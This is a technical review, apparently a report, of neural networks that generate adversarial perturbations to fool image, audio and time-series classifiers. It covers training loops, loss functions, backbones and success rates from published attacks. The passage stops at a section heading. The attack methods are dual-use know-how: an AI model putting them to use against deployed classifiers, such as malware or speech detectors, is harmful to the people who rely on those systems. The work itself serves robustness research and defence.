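# Generator architectures for adversarial examples in images, audio and other signals

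## How a perturbation generator works

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The alteration, or perturbation, can be too small for a person to notice. For example, a classifier may label a photograph a gibbon when it still looks like a panda to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early attacks of this kind to 1988 and lists work on simple spam filters from 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, how to produce such inputs for neural networks by following gradients. Most of the early work was on images, but speech recognisers, video classifiers and malware detectors turned out to have the same weakness.

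A perturbation generator is a neural network that learns to produce these alterations. It takes a clean input and returns either the perturbation or the altered input in one or a few forward passes (runs through the network's layers). Most designs come from image work, and researchers have since tried them on speech, environmental sound and sensor readings. How well image designs suit those signals is an open question, which researchers have addressed mostly through the generators they build. Some retrain an image network almost unchanged, some design the network around the signal, and others focus on the representation that the generator edits and the loss that it learns from. This grouping is the report's own and is based on how the attacks work.

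### Solving one input at a time

The older attacks compute the perturbation for each input from scratch. They use the loss of the victim model (the model under attack), which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The gradient of that loss with respect to the input shows which way to change each pixel or sample to make the answer worse.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the result back inside the allowed range around x. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat PGD as the stronger multi-step version of FGSM. In *Towards Evaluating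 the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) instead searched for the smallest perturbation that still produces the chosen wrong answer, by minimising a distance plus a weighted attack loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation of why such a small change is enough. Suppose a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn. The cap ε stays fixed while n can be many thousands, so many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the output. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

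The stronger attacks require a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of search for the right weight, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round, or 200,000 steps per image. Many of these steps were a precaution, since 1,000 steps reached 95% of the optimum in 92% of cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes Carlini-Wagner attacks as generally more powerful than FGSM but more demanding in computation.

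A generator shifts computation from the attack to training. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the time taken to produce 1,000 adversarial examples. An optimisation attack took over three hours, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and the paper's generator, AdvGAN, took under 0.01 seconds, excluding training time. The time saved over FGSM would hardly matter to most attackers. A generator is worth training if it matches the strength of the slow attacks at the speed of FGSM, and if there are enough inputs for the time saved to make up for the training time.

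### The training loop

*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly minimal version of the recipe for attacking time-series classifiers. The loop below follows that version but adds a common component, the distance loss in step 4.

1. Pass a clean input x through the generator G. The raw output G(x) has the same shape as x, and its values can be any size.
2. Squash and scale the output: δ = ε·tanh(G(x)). The hyperbolic tangent maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no entry of δ can exceed the perturbation budget ε in either direction.
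3. Form x′ = x + δ and feed it to the victim, whose weights stay frozen.
4. Compute the attack loss, which is low when the victim gives the wrong answer. Many designs add a distance loss, which grows with the size of the perturbation.
5. Send the gradient back through the victim into G, update G's weights only, and go on to the next batch.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the raw output for one audio sample is 0.8. Then tanh(0.8) is about 0.664, so the generator changes that sample by about 0.0066, roughly two thirds of the maximum.

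Freezing the victim does not take it out of the calculation. Writing θ for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives, for each entry of the perturbation, a contribution to the gradient of

∂L/∂x′ · ε(1 − tanh²(G(x))) · ∂G(x)/∂θ.

The first factor is the same kind of input gradient that FGSM uses. FGSM uses it to perturb a single input, whereas the generator stores its effect in weights that serve every later input. The middle factor comes from the tanh bound and shrinks as the raw output grows in magnitude. The term in brackets is about 0.56 at a raw output of 0.8, but about 0.01 at a raw output of 3. Once the generator pushes an entry hard against the budget, very little gradient comes back to change its direction, so the entry tends to stay there.

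Baronov and colleagues train with tanh and replace it with the sign function when they run the attack. Every entry then moves by the full ε, so the sample in the example moves by 0.01. They could not train with the sign function because it is flat almost everywhere and passes no useful gradient.

The tanh bound strictly caps the size of the change, so the basic version of GENADA needs no distance loss. Other designs rely on a distance loss to keep the change small. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) describes an early family of image generators that apply tanh to the finished image, which keeps pixel values valid but does not limit how far they move from the original.

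Some generators train alongside a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered inputs from clean ones. The generator pays a penalty when the discriminator succeeds. AdvGAN's full loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge.

Here L_adv is the attack loss, L_GAN is the discriminator's term, and α and β are weights that the attacker sets. The hinge term, max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), is zero until the overall length of the perturbation exceeds a chosen limit c. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues got 98.3% attack success with all three terms and 91.1% without the discriminator. Replacing the discriminator and hinge terms with a plain distance penalty gave 86.2%. The budget was the same throughout, so the extra terms helped on that task, but MNIST is one easy dataset and GENADA works without a discriminator. Xiao and colleagues also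 chose a least-squares form of the discriminator's loss because it trains more stably, which suggests that training two networks against each other can be unstable.

### Goals and access

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only with the answer the attacker chose. In step 4 of the loop, an untargeted generator therefore learns to raise the victim's loss on the true label, while a targeted one learns to lower the loss on the chosen label. With only two classes the goals coincide, so Baronov and colleagues can flip the label.

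An attack can use losses other than cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a classifier. Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack losses and found that the worst required perturbations three times as large as the best. Their preferred loss, which AdvGAN also uses, is computed from the logits, the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. It equals the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, and it stops decreasing once the target leads by a set margin.

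NIST distinguishes three settings by how much the attacker knows about the victim model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

Training the generator requires white-box access because step 5 of the training loop uses the victim's gradients, but the finished generator runs without that access. Xiao and colleagues call this combination "semi-whitebox". Baronov and colleagues describe their problem as black-box, but later state that training the basic generator requires white-box access to the victim. Both statements are defensible if "black-box" refers only to the moment of use, but a reader who takes it to cover the whole attack will overrate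 the attack.

An attacker without access to the victim's gradients can train the generator against a surrogate, their own model that stands in for the victim. Xiao and colleagues trained their surrogate to imitate the victim's outputs. The attack success rate against one classifier of small colour photographs was 10.3% with a surrogate fixed in advance. It rose to 78.5% when they kept querying the victim with the generator's latest outputs and updating the surrogate to match. Baronov and colleagues describe another method, which needs the victim's gradients only at the start. The attacker runs an iterative attack once over the training set, stores the perturbations, and trains the generator to copy them.

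### The building blocks

The loop works with any network G whose output has the same shape as its input. The papers use different main designs, or backbones, but four components recur.

A convolution slides a small set of weights along the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. In one dimension, with weights w₁ to w_k, the output at position i is w₁x_i + w₂x_{i+1} + … + w_k x_{i+k−1}. Because every position uses the same weights, the layer needs few of them and responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. However, each output depends on only a short stretch of the input. With ten stacked layers of three weights each, that stretch is 21 values, or 1.3 milliseconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz). Designers lengthen it by downsampling, which shrinks the signal so that each position covers more of the input.

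A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving y = x + F(x), so the block only has to learn F(x), the difference between y and x. Since the derivative of y with respect to x contains a 1 from the x term, gradients can pass directly through a deep stack of blocks. An encoder-decoder, which downsamples the input and then upsamples it, often has a series of residual blocks in the middle.

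The U-Net is an encoder-decoder with another kind of shortcut, the skip connection. Downsampling loses fine detail, such as the exact position of an edge or a click, and the decoder cannot recover it from the compressed features alone. A skip connection therefore copies the features from each encoder stage to the decoder stage of the same resolution, where they are usually stacked with the decoder's own features. U-Net skip connections reach across the network, unlike a residual connection, which spans one block and adds the block's input to its output.

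Self-attention lets every position draw on every other position in a single layer. The layer multiplies the input features X by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and returns

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores z into positive weights that sum to 1, by setting weight i to exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all j. Each output is then a weighted average of the values, with weights that depend on the input, whereas a convolution's weights are the same for every input. Networks that consist mainly of such layers are Transformers.

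Self-attention computes a score for every pair of positions in the signal. One second of 16 kHz audio has 16,000 positions and therefore 256 million pairs. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the scores for one set of attention weights in one layer fill about a gigabyte. Downsampling the audio sixteenfold leaves 1,000 positions and one million pairs, about as many as for the pixels of a 32-by-32 image. An audio generator with self-attention therefore nearly always compresses the signal first, and the attention layer cannot use whatever the compression discards.

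### What the input looks like as an array

To the generator an input is just an array of numbers, but the arrays differ in ways that matter for these blocks.

A colour image has height, width and three colour channels. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1 after scaling. Both spatial axes represent position, and an object moved up or to the right is still the same object.

A waveform is a long sequence of air-pressure readings, positive and negative, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Much of what a listener hears depends on how fast the readings oscillate, and a single reading means almost nothing by itself.

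A spectrogram is a table of how much energy a sound has at each frequency in each short window of time. Image networks can process it as an image, but its axes differ: moving a pattern along the time axis changes when the sound occurs, while moving it along the frequency axis changes the pitch. A spectrogram also usually omits the phase, the timing of each oscillation within its window, which software needs to rebuild the waveform. Because neighbouring windows overlap, an edited spectrogram may not correspond exactly to any sound.

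Time series vary in length and unit. The three datasets in GENADA have 144 to 235 points and one channel each, so full self-attention compares at most about 55,000 pairs of points, and the number of pairs is not the obstacle it is in audio. Recordings from several sensors have multiple channels, which, unlike pixels, have no natural left-to-right order.

A perturbation budget ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data, so attacks on differently scaled data can't be ranked by ε. Baronov and colleagues allow ε between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised series, while Xiao and colleagues use 0.3 on digit images and 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with pixel values up to 255.

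### Measuring the result

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives a wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, the answer the attacker chose. Papers on speech often shorten it to ASR, which is also the standard abbreviation for automatic speech recognition. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after the attack, whether or not the original prediction was right.

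The fooling rate and the untargeted success rate can differ. If an attack flips every prediction of a two-class model that is right on 90 of 100 inputs, the fooling rate is 100%, but the untargeted success rate is only 90%, because the other ten flips corrected mistakes. An attack that did nothing to the same model would have a fooling rate of zero and an untargeted success rate of 10%, from errors the model was already making. Counting only inputs that the victim first classified correctly excludes those errors. Baluja and Fischer made the equivalent correction for a targeted attack by leaving out digits that the classifier already placed in the target class.

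Neither rate measures how noticeable the perturbation is. In audio, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of signal power over perturbation power. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Power is the square of the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, so a signal with RMS 0.1 and a perturbation with RMS 0.005 have a power ratio of 400 and an SNR of 26 dB. If the generator instead moved every sample by a full ε of 0.01, as the sign function does, the ratio would fall to 100 and the SNR to 20 dB. Two attacks with the same budget can therefore differ by 6 dB. SNR is also an average over the clip, so it doesn't reflect that a perturbation masked by music may be audible in a pause.

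### Two meanings of "transfer"

Papers use the word "transfer" for two unrelated things. In architecture transfer, researchers reuse a generator design on another kind of input after retraining it. For example, a U-Net from image work can be trained on speech to fool a speech model. In example transfer, adversarial examples fool a model that the generator was not trained against, with no retraining.

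A generator's success against the classifier it trained on is no evidence that its examples will transfer to other classifiers. On handwritten digits, Baluja and Fischer's generators made the classifier they had trained against output the chosen digit 82.5% of the time, but a second classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights did so only 15.7% of the time. Baronov and colleagues use "transferability" in another sense, reporting under that heading that generators stay effective when their architecture differs from the victim's. If a generator has trained on that victim's gradients, this result shows that the two networks need not match, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work against a model not used in training.

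## Image generators: residual networks, U-Nets and self-attention

Between 2017 and 2020, a few research groups built the image generators that later work on sound and sensor readings borrowed from. The classifiers they attacked are now old, so the attacks' success rates are a poor guide to how well the same attacks would work against a current model. The generator designs have stayed relevant for longer. Most shrink the image, process it at low resolution and enlarge it again. They differ in what the network outputs, how its layers connect and the loss used to train it.

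### Redrawing the image or adding to it

Baluja and Fischer compared their approach to artistic style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting. The original style-transfer method ran gradient descent on every picture, and a later one trained a network to do the same job in a single pass. Their generators replace the per-image attack in the same way. The training loss has two terms:

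L = β·L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)).

Here g is the generator, f(x) is the victim's list of class probabilities, t is the target class and L₂ measures the distance between two arrays. The first term, weighted by β, keeps the new image close to the original. The second pulls the victim's output towards a list of probabilities that the function r constructs.

Baluja and Fischer's r raises the target class's probability to α times the current highest probability, leaves the other classes unchanged and then rescales the list to sum to 1. Suppose the victim gives 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to bird, the target is bird and α is 1.5. Bird rises to 1.05, and after rescaling the list is 0.54 for bird, 0.36 for cat and 0.10 for dog. Cat still ranks above dog. The simplest r would give bird a probability of 1, which is a much larger change in the output and so should require more alteration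 to the image. The method uses only the victim's outputs, so the training images need no labels.

They trained three generator designs on handwritten digits at three values of β. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the success rate by 25 to 27 percentage points for every design, but it also made the changes to the digits larger. At each value of β, the best and worst designs were only 6 to 7 points apart, and the best was always a plain fully connected network. When the distance limit is soft, a difference in permitted distortion can easily be mistaken for a difference in architecture.

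The larger experiment attacked Inception ResNet v2, then a leading classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some generators redrew the whole image, while others produced a perturbation that a final step added to the input. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test photographs that the classifier assigned to the target class, with means calculated across the four target classes.

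| Generator | Parameters | Output | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Deconv | 3.4M | Whole image | 83.0 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| Resize-Conv | 3.8M | Whole image | 69.8 | 61.4 | 91.1 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| Conv-Deconv | 12.8M | Whole image | 56.6 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Base-Deconv | 3.4M | Perturbation | 66.0 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
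| Conv-FC | 233.7M | Perturbation | 79.9 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 61.1 |

Base-Deconv starts with the victim's first few layers, with their trained weights, and enlarges the result with deconvolutions, which are learned upsampling layers. Resize-Conv enlarges with ordinary interpolation steps placed between convolutions. Conv-Deconv is a stack of convolutions followed by deconvolutions. Conv-FC ends in two fully connected layers, which contain nearly all of its parameters.

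Only the two Base-Deconv rows differ in nearly one choice, the output mode, with the same layers and training settings. Redrawing the image more than doubled the mean success rate. Part of that gap comes from the volcano target, on which both perturbation generators failed even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned their settings on volcano alone. Without volcano, the means are 88% for redrawing and 55% for perturbation. The perturbation version also preserved the original image much better, so the two were not compared at equal distortion. The three redrawing networks differ in size, upsampling method and starting weights, so the 13-point spread between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

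Both perturbation generators learned to add nearly the same pattern to every image, usually along the edges or in a corner. When the target class was soccer ball, Conv-FC added part of a faint ball in the lower left. Baluja and Fischer attribute this to its last layer, which has separate weights for every pixel and can therefore produce a specific output at each position.

The redrawing networks adapted their changes to each image, but they lost fine detail in downsampling. Those with deconvolutions also tended to leave a checkerboard pattern. Resize-Conv avoided it but produced very smooth pictures. The networks tended to put the adversarial changes in busy regions because they could not redraw those regions accurately anyway. In one photograph of a dog, the sky stayed almost untouched while the edges of the dog's face changed a lot.

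Later designs address the loss of detail in two ways. A U-Net uses skip connections to preserve detail, and a generator whose output is added to the original image does not have to reproduce that detail.

### One pattern for all images, or one for each

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) chose the additive form in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* because it gives better control over the size of the change. Their framework, GAP, has a mode of attack that deliberately uses a single repeated pattern, which Baluja and Fischer had found by accident.

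In this universal mode, the generator's only input is an array of random numbers, which the attacker draws once and reuses throughout training. The generator outputs a single perturbation. The attacker adds it to every image in the batch and uses the victim's errors on those images to train the generator. After training, the attacker can discard the generator and keep the perturbation. In the input-dependent mode, the generator takes the photograph as input instead of the random array, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

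GAP limits the size of the perturbation by multiplying the whole output by min(1, ε/‖G‖), where ‖G‖ is the size of the raw output. If the limit is a change of 10 per pixel value and the raw output for three values is 20, 10 and 5, the scaled perturbation is 10, 5 and 2.5, which keeps the proportions of the pattern. A tanh bound would instead squash each value separately and push all the large ones close to the limit.

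The untargeted loss is −log H, where H = −log p is the cross-entropy on the true label and p is the probability the victim assigns to that label. The outer logarithm divides the gradient by H. When p is 0.9, H is about 0.1 and the gradient grows roughly tenfold. When p is 0.01, H is 4.6 and the gradient shrinks to about a fifth. Applied image by image, the loss concentrates training on the images for which the generator has not yet fooled the victim. Poursaeed and colleagues found that aiming for the victim's least likely class worked about as well.

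When each pixel value could change by up to 10 out of 255, GAP's universal mode had fooling rates of 83.7% on VGG-16 and 80.1% on VGG-19, two older convolutional classifiers. An earlier method that built a universal perturbation by accumulating per-image attacks reached 78.8% and 77.8%. Under a limit on the perturbation's overall length, GAP again had higher fooling rates on both VGG networks, but on ResNet-152 it reached 79.5%, compared with 88.5% for the earlier method.

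The input-dependent mode was not always stronger. On VGG-16 it reached 80.8% at the same limit of 10, while the universal pattern reached 83.7%. A generator that takes the image as input could still output the universal pattern for every image, so its best possible result is at least as good. The shortfall must come from training, and Poursaeed and colleagues note that the input-dependent generator converged to simple patterns that changed the prediction for most images.

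Targeted attacks benefited far more than untargeted ones from using the image as input. Against Inception-v3, averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes, the universal mode succeeded on 52.0% of images and the input-dependent mode on 89.1%. Both used a residual generator and the same perturbation limit, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the input. It is probably harder for one fixed pattern to move images from a thousand classes to the same target class than to cause any misclassification.

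### Residual generators against U-Nets

Poursaeed and colleagues took two backbones from image-to-image translation, in which a network turns, for example, a sketch into a photograph. These were the U-Net and the encoder-decoder with residual blocks in the middle, usually called the ResNet generator. They report that the ResNet generator outperformed the U-Net in most of their experiments.

No table of paired success rates supports that sentence. In their universal results, Poursaeed and colleagues used the U-Net when they limited the overall length of the perturbation and the ResNet generator when they limited the largest single change. The U-Net's 93.9% on VGG-16 and the ResNet generator's 83.7% therefore come from different kinds of limit, which are hard to compare. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every one of them by 10 gives an overall length of about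 3,880. The U-Net's limit was only 2,000, but it could change some values by more than 10.

They come closest to a direct comparison in a test on semantic segmentation, in which the victim model labels every pixel of a street scene. They describe a U-Net and a ResNet generator as similar in performance, but the U-Net took 132.8 milliseconds per image and the ResNet generator took 335.7. The U-Net would therefore be the better choice for that task.

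Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) tested the backbones against each other in *CAG*, while comparing GAP with their own generator. They trained GAP with each backbone, using the same five target classes, the same three ImageNet classifiers and the same limit on the perturbation's overall length. Both versions took up about 30 megabytes. The table gives targeted success rates, averaged over three classifiers in each column.

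| GAP backbone | Classifiers used in training | Classifiers not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 98.09% | 85.66% |
| ResNet generator | 91.95% | 80.33% |

The U-Net generator scored about six points higher than the ResNet generator on the training classifiers and about five points higher on the unseen ones, the opposite of what Poursaeed and colleagues reported. Its lead on the unseen classifiers came from two of the three, as the ResNet generator was slightly ahead on VGG-13, at 86.27% to 85.69%.

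This is a much better test than anything in the GAP paper, but Phan and colleagues used the configuration of their own attack, which has the same U-Net, so the settings may have suited it better. They also chose only five of the 1,000 classes and didn't report how much results varied between training runs. Even a fair win for the U-Net wouldn't show that skip connections were the cause, because U-Net and ResNet generators differ in other ways too. The two papers used different victims and budgets, so both findings could be correct for their own experiments. A designer who moves to another signal therefore can't assume that either backbone has been proven better on images.

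### How wide the generator is

The number of filters in each layer is easier to test by itself. Wang and Yu (2019) did so in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, a study on defence. They mainly proposed training a classifier and a perturbation generator against each other from scratch, so that the classifier would learn to resist the generator's perturbations. To measure the strength of different generators, they also trained several against a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 image classifier.

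The autoencoder is a small ResNet generator. It reduces a 32-by-32 image to 8 by 8, applies six residual blocks and enlarges the result, with a tanh at the end. The narrow version starts with 8 filters and the wide one with 64, and the later layers scale in proportion. A convolution has weights for every pair of input and output filters, so making the network eight times as wide gives it about 64 times as many weights.

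Wang and Yu included two generators that don't take the image as input. One takes random noise and the other takes the true label, which amounts to storing one perturbation for each of the ten classes. The table shows the classifiers' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The second classifier has the same design as the first but different random starting weights, and no generator was trained against it.

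| Attack | Accuracy of the victim | Accuracy of the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 90.54% |
| Narrow autoencoder | 31.07% | 41.40% |
| Wide autoencoder | 6.08% | 14.74% |
| Random-noise generator | 45.27% | 58.68% |
| Label generator | 11.17% | 23.29% |
| PGD | 1.32% | 22.88% |

Widening the autoencoder cut the victim's accuracy by a further 25 points, a far larger effect than the choice between U-Net and ResNet generators had in Phan and colleagues' test, though on another dataset and in an untargeted attack. The wide autoencoder was nearly as effective as PGD against the victim and more effective against the second classifier. Differences in performance between generators of different sizes can therefore be mostly due to capacity, whatever blocks the generators contain.

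The narrow autoencoder also did worse than the label generator, which can produce only ten patterns. The two generators differ in several ways, since the label generator receives the correct label while the autoencoder has to infer it from the image. Even so, access to the image clearly doesn't help much if the network is too small to use it.

The generator's capacity hardly mattered against a strong defence. A victim trained on PGD examples had 75.30% accuracy, which fell to 72.74% under the narrow autoencoder, 71.26% under the wide one and 70.15% under the label generator. Width also made almost no difference to Wang and Yu's own defence. Classifiers trained together with a narrow or a wide autoencoder kept 33.56% and 33.38% accuracy, respectively, under PGD. Wang and Yu concluded that step sizes and the number of updates affected the result more than the generator's architecture did.

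### What a discriminator contributes

AdvGAN, the generator of Xiao and colleagues, also uses an architecture from image-to-image translation. Its novelty is in the loss, which has three terms. The attack loss and the limit on the perturbation's size resemble those used for other generators, but the discriminator's term is unusual. The discriminator is trained on real images from the original class only, so an altered image of a 3 must still look like other 3s as well as stay close to the image it came from.

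Xiao and colleagues tested how visible AdvGAN's changes were on 100 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. The altered photographs all made Inception-v3 give the chosen wrong answer. Online workers saw each original beside its altered version for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the altered image in 49.4% of 500 judgements, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the changes were hard to see, but weak evidence that the discriminator made them so. No pixel value could change by more than 0.01, about 2.5 steps out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1, and that limit alone may have hidden the changes. The workers also saw no images from a generator trained without a discriminator.

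Examples made against undefended classifiers were also tested on versions that had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. AdvGAN beat both FGSM and an optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its success rates were low, from 5.6% to 29.5%. In a public contest to attack a defended digit classifier, AdvGAN with full access to the model reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.79% for PGD using the same attack loss.

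These comparisons set attacks that use both a generator and a discriminator against attacks that use neither, so they can't show which part helped. The only direct evidence is the ablation on handwritten digits, where removing the discriminator lowered attack success by about seven points. But Poursaeed and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that adding a discriminator's loss to GAP worsened their results on universal perturbations. A universal perturbation has to work on every image, so perhaps also requiring each result to look natural constrains it too much.

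### One generator for many target classes

A targeted generator is normally trained for one target class. Covering all of ImageNet's classes with GAP would take 1,000 separately trained networks of about 30 megabytes each, or about 30 gigabytes in total. Phan and colleagues built CAG to cover all the classes with a single U-Net.

The method gives the generator the target as part of its input. For each class, CAG stores a learned array with the same height and width as the image, called a label embedding. To attack a photograph, it stacks six layers of the same size:

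- the three colour channels,
- the embedding of the true class,
- the embedding of the target class,
- a class activation map, which marks the regions that most influenced a classifier's score for the true class.

During training, the attacker picks a random wrong class for each image and updates the embeddings together with the U-Net's weights. On CIFAR-10, the embeddings of similar classes, such as car and truck or horse and deer, ended up close together.

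The embeddings take up most of the memory. For 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels, they hold about 50 million numbers, or roughly 192 megabytes, and the U-Net adds another 30 megabytes. The total of 222 megabytes is less than a hundredth of what a separate generator for each class would need. With targets drawn from all 1,000 classes, CAG succeeded on 97.14% of images against the classifiers it had trained on and 93.42% against three others.

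A drawback of CAG is that the attacker needs the true label and an activation map for every image, as well as the trained generator. Making the map requires a classifier, but this doesn't have to be the victim model. Phan and colleagues used ResNet-18 throughout.

CAG and the U-Net version of GAP performed about equally on their training classifiers when both aimed at the same five classes. On unseen classifiers, CAG scored 94.62% and GAP scored 85.66%. Both use the same backbone, so it can't explain the nine-point gap, but CAG differs from GAP in other ways. It shares one network among all targets and adds a loss that keeps the altered image's activation map for the target class close to the original map. It also uses dropout, which randomly removes parts of the perturbation during training so that the attack does not depend on any one of them.

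Phan and colleagues tested dropout separately on CIFAR-10. Raising the dropout rate from zero to 0.3 increased the average success rate on five unseen classifiers from about 83% to 89%. This gain is at least as large as the difference between the two backbones on unseen ImageNet classifiers, and dropout adds no weights to the generator.

### Later changes to the image designs

More recent work also uses image generators to protect photographs from unauthorised use. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a perturbation generator to make "unlearnable examples", images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to stop a model trained on them from learning anything useful. The generator still outputs a perturbation and adds it to the image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

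Cai and colleagues found that earlier protections of this kind relied mostly on high frequencies, which carry an image's fine texture, and that a simple low-pass filter largely undid them. Their solution keeps the backbone unchanged. At each training step, they convert the altered image into its component frequencies, delete a random band and convert it back, so the perturbation must be effective without those frequencies. They also reward the generator for spreading the perturbation's energy across frequencies. The reward is the entropy −Σ P(u,v) log P(u,v), where P(u,v) is the share of the energy at one frequency, and it is highest when all shares are equal. FUSE protects training data, so its results don't measure attacks on trained models. Filtering could well weaken those attacks too, since a victim may filter its inputs.

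None of the generators these groups describe uses self-attention. Phan and colleagues use "attention" to mean the regions in a classifier's class activation map, and Cai and colleagues use a Transformer only as a classifier. One likely reason, as with audio, is the number of pairs of positions that self-attention has to score. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.5 billion pairs, but halving its height and width three times reduces that to about 615,000. The low-resolution middle of a ResNet generator or U-Net is therefore the obvious place for self-attention, which could relate distant parts of the image that a few residual blocks would not connect.

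Tang, Wang, Lou and Xiong designed another image generator, the Adversarial Imitation Network (2021), because they thought earlier generators made perturbations that were too large. Researchers later adapted it to attack speech models.

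## The case that image generators carry over to audio

The simplest argument for reusing image generators on sound is that a digital recording is an array of numbers, and the training loop does not require that array to be a picture. Convolution weights are learned, so retraining can in principle adapt them to the differences between photographs and speech. A designer who accepts this argument will take a good image generator and change only what the shape of the data requires.

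A designer can adapt an image generator to a waveform either by replacing the generator's two-dimensional filters with one-dimensional ones or by folding the waveform into rows so that the original filters still fit. Most of the evidence for either method comes from attacks on speaker recognition, where a model identifies who is talking. Image designs suit this task well because the victim model gives one label per recording, as an image classifier gives one label per picture. The attack losses from image work therefore need almost no adjustment.

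### A recipe for flattening a network

Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2019), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, describe WaveGAN, a network that turns random numbers into one-second sounds. WaveGAN doesn't attack anything, but its designers also offered it as a recipe for converting other image generators. They started from DCGAN, a widely used image generator, and made four changes:

1. Replace each 5-by-5 filter with a one-dimensional filter of length 25.
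2. Enlarge the signal fourfold at each layer, where DCGAN doubles both height and width.
3. Remove batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the training batch.
4. Train with WGAN-GP, a method in which the discriminator helps to estimate the distance between real and generated data instead of labelling each example real or fake.

The first two changes keep the number of weights and operations the same, since 5 × 5 is 25 and 2 × 2 is 4. DCGAN's 64-by-64 output corresponds to 4,096 audio samples, about a quarter of a second at 16 kHz. One extra layer raises this to 16,384 samples, slightly more than a second.

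The filters are long because sound repeats. Donahue and colleagues found that the main patterns in small patches of photographs were gradients and edges, while those in short slices of speech were waves of different frequencies. One cycle of a 440 Hz tone lasts about 36 samples, so a filter of length 5 covers about a seventh of a cycle and a filter of length 25 covers about two thirds.

Flattening also made a minor fault of image generators worse. The upsampling layers that leave checkerboard patterns in pictures leave a faint tone in audio. Real recordings contain similar tones, so the discriminator can't reject a sound just for having one. However, the generated tone always starts at the same point in its cycle, and a discriminator could learn to recognise generated sounds from that alone. Donahue and colleagues prevented this by randomly shifting the discriminator's features by a few samples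 at each layer. This raised WaveGAN's inception score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the outputs are, from 4.12 to 4.67.

"Adversarial Audio Synthesis" also describes an image network trained on spectrograms with hardly any change to its design. Listeners correctly identified 66% of its spoken digits and 58% of WaveGAN's, compared with 95% of real recordings, but they rated WaveGAN's sound quality higher, at 2.3 out of 5 against 1.9. Both adapted image generators produced recognisable speech of poor quality. That may be good enough for an attack, since a perturbation generator only has to alter existing speech.

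### Disguising the perturbation as birdsong

*Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma, 2019) was an early attempt to use this recipe for an attack. The image version places a small generated picture of a moth on a photograph, where it can be plainly visible without arousing suspicion. The discriminator compares the generated patch with real pictures of moths, while the victim model's loss pushes the generator towards patches that cause the chosen wrong answer. AdvGAN's discriminator instead evaluates the whole altered image.

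For the audio version, Yakura and colleagues replaced the image network with WaveGAN and the moth pictures with recordings of birds. They mixed the generated chirps into a clip of a person saying "yes" and another of a person saying "no". The target classifier, which sorts short spoken commands into 12 possible labels, labeled both clips "stop". All 25 online listeners wrote down the original words. Six mentioned birds in the background, and none found the clips suspicious.

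The trial covered only two recordings and one target word, and Yakura and colleagues gave no success rate for audio. In the image experiments, they also trained a new generator for each combination of picture and target, which loses the speed that is normally the reason to use a generator. So the trial shows only that an image attack can work on sound with a different network and reference data.

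### A five-layer attacker

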